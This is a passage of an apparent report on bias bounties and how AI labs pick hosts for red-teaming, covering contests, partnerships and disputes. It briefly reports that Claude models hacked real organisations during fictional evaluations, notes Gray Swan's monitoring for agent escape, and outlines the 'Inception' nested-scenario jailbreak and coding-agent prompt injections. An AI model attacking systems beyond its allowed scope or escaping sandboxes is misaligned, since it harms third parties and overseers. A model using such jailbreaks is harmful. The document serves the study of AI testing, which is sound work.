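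Hoodlet accepted that the organisers were doing something new and had no established way to classify or score findings. ConductorAI changed some rules before the second round to steer testers towards the findings it wanted. Both companies held a cordial debriefing with Hoodlet afterwards and said they had learned a lot from the reports.

The Defense Department, Bugcrowd and ConductorAI published no findings. In Bugcrowd's press release, ConductorAI's founder called the two firms' partnership "highly successful". The head of the department's AI office, Craig Martell, had said that the outcome could strongly affect its AI policies, but without a report the public can't judge whether it did. The department had promised a second contest soon after the first, but Kucenko and colleagues found no trace of it.

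### Bugcrowd's categories and private assessments

Bugcrowd cited its work with the department when it added eight types of bias to version 1.14 of its public severity scheme.

| Type | Bugcrowd's definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Representation bias | Training data leaves out a group or includes too little about it |
| Pre-existing bias | Training data carries historical or societal prejudices |
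| Processing bias | The way an algorithm processes data leads to biased decisions |
| Aggregation bias | A model systematically favours some demographic groups when it processes data |
| Confirmation bias | A model selects information that supports existing beliefs |
| Systemic bias | A model consistently favours certain groups for structural or historical reasons |
| Context ignorance | A model makes unfair decisions because it ignores the wider context |
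| Implicit bias | Developers bring their own biases into the system |

Most of these types describe where a bias comes from, which a tester usually can't see. If a chatbot keeps recommending men for officer training, the cause might be too few women in the training data, prejudice in the data, or both, and at least four of the labels would fit. The definitions may help a developer who can inspect the data, but a triager can't use them to decide whether a particular answer is biased.

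In its private AI Bias Assessments, Bugcrowd leaves the final decision on each finding to the customer, as in its other programmes. According to a data sheet quoted by Kucenko and colleagues, the customer also sets the scope, severity scoring and reward structure, with Bugcrowd's guidance. This makes disputes easy to resolve, but it lets a company decide how seriously to take bias in its own AI.

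Bugcrowd promoted the assessments partly as a way to meet government requirements. It linked the new bias types to the EU's AI Act and to US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Humane Intelligence's challenges

In 2022 Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit whose founders had helped organise Twitter's contest, offered $16,000 for models that labelled synthetic faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group. Unlike Twitter's entrants, participants were building fairer models rather than reporting flaws in someone else's, and their scores depended partly on whether accuracy differed between groups.

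Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury led after Twitter, has taken a similar approach. It announced its first challenge as one of ten, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

| Start | Subject | What entrants produced | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Harmful answers from language models | Prompts, synthetic data or models that predict such answers | $9,900 |
| September 2024 | Hateful image propaganda | Image classifiers | $10,000 |
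| 2024 | Tree-planting sites, with the Indian Forest Service | Essays, data analysis or site recommendations | $10,000 |
| October 2025 | Video meetings for neurodivergent people | Designs or machine-learning tools | $6,000 |
| August 2026 | Gaps in open map data | Estimates of map coverage across the US | $9,500 |

The first challenge covered factual errors, bias and misleading answers, with three levels of difficulty for each. Beginners looked for gaps in a test dataset and wrote prompts that drew harmful answers. Staff graded the prompts on how many worked and how varied they were. Advanced entrants built a model to estimate how likely a prompt was to draw a bad answer, and Humane Intelligence measured the model's accuracy on data the entrants hadn't seen. The beginners' task was the closest to ordinary red-teaming and paid the least, at $800 per winner compared with $1,500 at the advanced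 level.

The counterterrorism company Revontulet helped organise the second challenge, a contest to detect hateful propaganda, particularly from far-right groups. Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty 2* (2024) describes the task as building a model that marks each image as hateful or not. The organisers compared the results with their own labels. Advanced entrants also altered images to try to fool their models. Because of the material, entrants had to be adults and sign a waiver, and there was no beginners' level.

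Scoring a classifier is much easier than judging an argument about harm, but people can still disagree about which images are hateful. Whoever labelled the images had to decide, and an entrant who classified an image differently would lose points, even if they thought the label was wrong.

The accessibility challenge in late 2025 left more room for judgement. Entrants looked for ways that conferencing platforms such as Zoom fail neurodivergent people, and proposed improvements. They could choose a design or machine-learning track. Humane Intelligence's *Programs and services* names CoNA Lab and Valence AI as partners in the challenge, and lists Alex Hana among the winners at both the beginner and intermediate design levels.

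Chowdhury stepped down as the nonprofit's chief executive in 2025 and founded a public benefit corporation with the same name, according to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*. Mala Kumar became interim executive director. In December the nonprofit announced it was moving its challenges to Zindi, a site for data-science competitions.

Zindi scheduled its *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* for 28 August to 31 October 2026. The challenge was to test whether open maps, which emergency services use, cover the places most exposed to climate risk less well than other places. Entrants estimated the gaps in each US census tract, and Zindi ranked them for the main prizes by how closely their estimates matched figures the organisers had already calculated.

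Each entry also received an automatic scorecard showing how the gaps affected groups such as tribal and rural communities, but the scorecard didn't affect the ranking. A separate $500 prize went to the best discovery of a bias that the scorecard didn't capture. This prize was the part of the contest most like a bias bounty, and made up about a twentieth of the listed prize money. The scorecard may be more useful in the long run, because Zindi plans to make it available for future competitions on other subjects.

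Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth have proposed a way to pay for improvements that the organisers don't already know about. In their design, as Kucenko and colleagues summarise it, entrants name a group for which a model performs badly and submit a better model for that group. The organisers check the claim on data the entrant hasn't seen. If the new model does perform better, they can use it for that group and keep the old one for everyone else.

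The reward can depend on the size of the group and the size of the improvement. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of users, and the new model cuts its error rate from 30 percent to 20 percent. The overall error rate then falls by half a percentage point (0.05 × 10). The same improvement for 1 percent of users would lower it by a tenth of a point, so a payment based on this figure would again favour larger groups. An organiser could fix that by paying for the improvement within the group. The method also requires correct answers to measure errors against, which don't exist for outputs such as a chatbot's offensive joke.

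### Access, ownership and follow-up

In *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), a study for the Algorithmic Justice League, Josh Kenway, Camille François and colleagues examined what designers of bias bounties could learn from security. They warned against putting technical skill above the knowledge of people in other fields and in affected communities. David Barnard-Wills of the consultancy Trilateral Research similarly told Tech Monitor that the language of hacking may put off the people who suffer discrimination.

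The winners' backgrounds fit this concern. Four of the five programmes that Kucenko and colleagues studied were open to the public, yet most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. But a list of winners doesn't show who else entered, and technical skill would help in many of these contests. Twitter's organisers wrote that some participants in their 2021 contest had no expertise in machine learning. Humane Intelligence offers video tutorials and beginners' levels, and its tree-planting challenge accepted essays.

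Taking part can also be risky. For *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), Nathan Dennler and colleagues held a workshop on how bias bounties affect queer people. Participants worried that testers might have to reveal private information, including their sexuality, to demonstrate a harm. They also saw a conflict of interest when companies run bounties on their own systems, and wanted affected communities to own the bounties instead. Dennler also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the two works aren't entirely independent.

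Rules on who owns the work and what entrants may publish vary widely. Twitter let entrants publish their findings after a set period, and Bias Buccaneers let them keep all rights to their work. On Zindi, the top three must assign the copyright in their code to the site. Kucenko and colleagues couldn't establish what testers in the Defense Department's contest were allowed to disclose, although Hoodlet published a detailed account.

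The Algorithmic Justice League argues that hosts tend to side with the companies that pay them when deciding whether to release a report. *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (Smith, 2022) recommends, among other measures, guaranteeing some form of public disclosure. Confidentiality is easier to defend for a jailbreak that others could misuse than for evidence that a system treats people unfairly, since those people may need that evidence to complain.

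None of these contests obliged anyone to fix what entrants found. Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination* advises organisers to say what they can change afterwards and how long it will take. Companies may be reluctant to promise much, because correcting a bias can mean collecting new data or withdrawing the model.

Another difficulty for Humane Intelligence is that it often studies systems that neither it nor its partners control. Zoom wasn't a named partner in the accessibility challenge, so a winning design might never reach the people it was for. But the Indian Forest Service helped organise the tree-planting challenge and could use the results. The workshop participants proposed that affected communities own bounties. Those communities would be freer to publish the findings, but they would still need the developer's cooperation to change the model.

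## How labs choose a host

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have explained why they want outside testers. Anthropic wrote that its partners supply test scenarios "more diverse than we could build alone" and assess its models independently. OpenAI said that the security startup Cathedral would bring "differentiated expertise and approaches". Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now requires.

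These statements explain why a lab seeks outside help, but not why OpenAI uses Bugcrowd and Anthropic uses HackerOne. Outsiders have to infer the reasons from what the labs have done. Customer testimonials don't help much. For example, HackerOne quotes an endorsement from Anthropic's security chief, but it doesn't compare HackerOne with any other host.

The biggest factor in a lab's choice of host is the need for a particular skill. A lab might also stay with a host because they already have a contract, or choose one that can keep a test secret or help sort reports.

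### Staying with a familiar host

OpenAI put its safety bounty on Bugcrowd, where it already had a security bounty. Anthropic has stayed with HackerOne for its jailbreak bounties, its public security bounty and reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks.

A lab that adds a second programme saves work by staying with its current host, because it can keep the same contract, payment system and tester accounts. OpenAI's staff also move reports between its two bounties, which is easier if both are on one platform.

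Still, two labs are a small sample, and they may have stayed because they liked the service. Continuity also can't explain why they first chose these hosts. It probably matters less for one-off contests, which are easier to move. Humane Intelligence, for example, moved its challenges to Zindi.

### Secrecy and vetting

Labs often restrict access when a test involves unreleased safeguards or dangerous knowledge. Anthropic invited selected testers to attack its filters before release, and OpenAI runs private campaigns on biological risk. A tester who finds a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model could use it to do harm until the lab blocks it. The lab therefore wants to know who the testers are and wants them to promise confidentiality.

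This is a better explanation of why some programmes are closed than of who hosts them, since Bugcrowd, HackerOne and Gray Swan all run tests open only to selected people. A dangerous subject does not always lead to a closed programme, either. For example, Anthropic let the public attack its 2025 demo, which used questions about chemical weapons.

Labs also have to consider whether the test itself is safe. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Claude models hacked real organisations in three incidents during Anthropic’s cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that the incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. The exercises were supposed to be fictional. In one, Claude played an employee of a made-up company and attacked its internal systems.

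Anthropic responded by suspending outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them, with new requirements for organisations that run high-risk tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. A host that wants this work will probably have to show both that its testers are trustworthy and that its test environments are secure.

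### Sorting AI-written reports

Because AI-written reports have made triage slower, a lab might choose a host that has enough staff to sort reports on its behalf.

Reviewers' workload depends on the total number of reports, including invalid ones. OpenAI's count of 409 rewarded issues doesn't include the reports its reviewers rejected. Suppose a programme receives 100 reports a month, 12 of them valid, and each report takes half an hour to check. The reviewers spend 50 hours a month, or about four hours per valid report. If AI tools raise the total to 1,000 without adding any valid reports, the reviewers need 500 hours, or about 42 per valid report.

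So far, though, companies have mostly responded by changing their rules. GitHub limited access to part of its bounty, and OpenAI pays bonuses for well-documented reports. OpenAI's own teams triage reports to its safety bounty, even though its host, Bugcrowd, sells triage as a service. Bugcrowd's capacity to sort reports is therefore a weak explanation for why OpenAI chose it, at least for that programme.

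Mozilla stopped accepting most reports about its websites and online services on 11 September 2026. According to Mozilla's *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program*, the bounty will reopen in the first quarter of 2027, and Mozilla still wants reports of critical flaws until then. The notice gives no reason. Mozilla may have been receiving too many poor reports, since accepting only critical ones reduces reviewers' work, but a smaller budget or a redesign of the programme could also explain the pause. Three weeks after the pause began, Mozilla published new terms for 0DIN, its bounty for AI models, so that programme doesn't seem to have been affected.

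### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan's contests are the main alternative to a bounty for testing models. A contest, unlike a bounty, has targets, a closing date and prize money that are set in advance.

Gray Swan opened its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that most targets at the time were chatbots and that contestants could break models from every company. Contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled testers could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

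On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet, on prompt injection against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than five times what Anthropic paid the winners of its 2025 demo. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

Sharing a contest makes sense for the sponsors because they all face the same kind of attack, and each would otherwise have to build its own test environments and attract its own testers.

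Gray Swan's test environments are simulated, so if a contestant tricks an agent into sending private files to a stranger, no real person's files leave the system. Gray Swan and other firms working for it attack the environments to check whether an agent could escape. Gray Swan also monitors agents during tests for signs that they have escaped through an unknown flaw. A person must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore an agent that misbehaves. After Anthropic's incidents, these precautions may matter to labs as much as the size of a host's crowd.

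A lab can use Gray Swan for both open contests and secret tests. Gray Swan's public Arena uses only models with their safeguards in place. The company also runs private arenas for leading labs, sometimes with the safeguards removed. It vets the participants, who sign confidentiality agreements.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the tester has to configure the environment and place the attack where the agent will find it.

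Gray Swan's online community has not shrunk from its earlier size of about 15,000, although Fredrikson said it would have without a lot of work by the company. That figure comes from a Discord chat server, which people can join without testing anything.

Fredrikson has a commercial reason to stress how rare good testers are, because Gray Swan sells access to them, but has also said that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates. Gray Swan can invite top performers to work on tests for its clients, so a contest can also help a company short of skilled testers recruit them.

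### Partnerships with specialists

Labs also work directly with security firms. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Cathedral would join its next internal security sprint, a period of concentrated testing. Cathedral's researchers would join OpenAI's staff in using the company's models to attack its defences. Four days later OpenAI announced that another firm, Hacktron, would test whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

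Hacktron had already broken into OpenAI. In *Hacking OpenAI*, its researchers rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) described how they did it on 25 July. They combined a flaw in the image software behind OpenAI's community forum with a mistake in its single sign-on system, which lets people use one login for several services.

The two flaws gave Hacktron's researchers control of several employees' ChatGPT accounts, through which they could reach OpenAI's internal code on GitHub. To prove this without seeing anything sensitive, they used an employee's Codex agent to propose a change to the code. A successful break-in is better evidence of skill than the size of a crowd or a customer's praise. OpenAI later asked Hacktron to examine similar connections between its systems and outside services.

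Showing what it could do may also have helped Cathedral win the work. A week before OpenAI announced the partnership, Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. But OpenAI may already have agreed to the partnership by then.

A partnership suits internal systems because the lab can give a few people access that it wouldn't give the public. But a small team may miss problems that a larger and more varied crowd would notice. OpenAI has also kept its public bounties, and raised their top rewards the same month.

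As part of its External Red Team Alliance, launched in July 2026, Microsoft is recruiting a network of specialists in particular languages, regions or kinds of attack who can join its tests. Someone who speaks only English, for example, may not notice that a model has given a dangerous answer in Hindi.

The other part of the alliance supports 18 university labs on six continents. Pistorius (2026) reported that the University of Washington received $25,000. If every lab received the same amount, the total would be $450,000. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't require the labs to test its models or deliver results. This protects the labs' independence, but it also means the gifts support research in general and don't replace a bounty.

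### Several hosts at once

The larger developers divide their testing between hosts.

| Company | Work | Host or partner |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws and some safety problems | Bugcrowd |
| OpenAI | Tests of models before release | Gray Swan |
| OpenAI | Internal systems and links to outside services | Cathedral and Hacktron |
| Anthropic | Security flaws and universal jailbreaks | HackerOne |
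| Anthropic | Prompt injection against agents | Gray Swan |
| Google | Its AI bounty | Google |
| Google | Prompt injection against agents | Gray Swan |
| Mozilla | Flaws in its websites and online services | HackerOne |
| Mozilla | Flaws in other companies' AI models | 0DIN |

The best evidence that labs choose a host by task is that OpenAI did not stay with Bugcrowd for everything, even though Bugcrowd sells penetration tests of AI systems. Mozilla owns a bounty host but publishes the policy for its web bounty on HackerOne. Staying with the same host probably matters most when a lab adds another ordinary bounty, for which Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer much the same service.

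### When the lab writes the rules

A lab usually writes the rules and makes the final decision on whether a tester has followed them, whichever host it uses. In October 2026, this arrangement led to a public dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a startup founded a few months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency.

Cathedral tested Anthropic under a programme that authorises outsiders to look for flaws. According to Chowdhary, Cathedral's agents broke in within less than 12 hours through third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but said it had not reached source code, model weights (a model's trained parameters) or customers' conversations with Claude.

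Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a vendor's (Futurism, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). Both this and Cathedral's claim of 12 hours could be true if the 12 hours exclude the failed attempts.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum. That doesn't answer the accusation, because a tester can access very little data and still leave things out of a report.

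Both companies had an interest in how the story came out. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so an alarming result is good advertising for it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He judged that Cathedral had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better, but noted that such software is a problem for companies generally.

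Stamos's view supports the finding, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules. An independent reviewer could compare both companies' logs to establish what the agents did. Without one, the company that the report embarrasses also judges whether the tester behaved properly. This is a serious risk for a tester, because breaking the rules turns an authorised test into a break-in.

Testers also lose control over what the public learns. Aonan Guan reported prompt injections in AI coding agents. GitHub first dismissed the one in its Copilot agent as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, but later paid for the report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, Google and GitHub gave none of the flaws CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security vulnerabilities. Vulnerability scanners rely on these numbers, so they won't warn people who still run an affected version.

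A complaint in December 2026 concerned a jailbreak that Anthropic had supposedly dealt with. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the complaint from IEEE Spectrum, a researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had described seven jailbreaks in July. The researcher reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

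A few days before Anthropic's November share sale, the researcher retried Inception, one of the two methods, and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic didn't answer reports about this.

This is one side's account, and people could disagree about what "resolved" means. If a fix cut a jailbreak's success rate from 90 percent to 10 percent, someone who tried it ten times would still have a 65 percent chance of it working at least once. Anthropic could call that a large improvement, while the researcher could reasonably say that the jailbreak still worked. Publishing the success rate before and after a fix would help settle such disagreements.

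Anthropic's policy of having testers email jailbreaks may add to the problem, because testers can check the status of a HackerOne report but have to wait for a reply to an email.

The researcher had another outlet. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that coordinates reports of security flaws, has published a notice about a jailbreak called Inception, probably the same one. The user asks a model to imagine a scenario, then a second scenario inside the first, and keeps prompting until the safeguards fail. The notice lists ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek among the affected services. It puts the flaw on a public record that no AI lab controls, though it doesn't prove that the jailbreak still worked on Claude in November.
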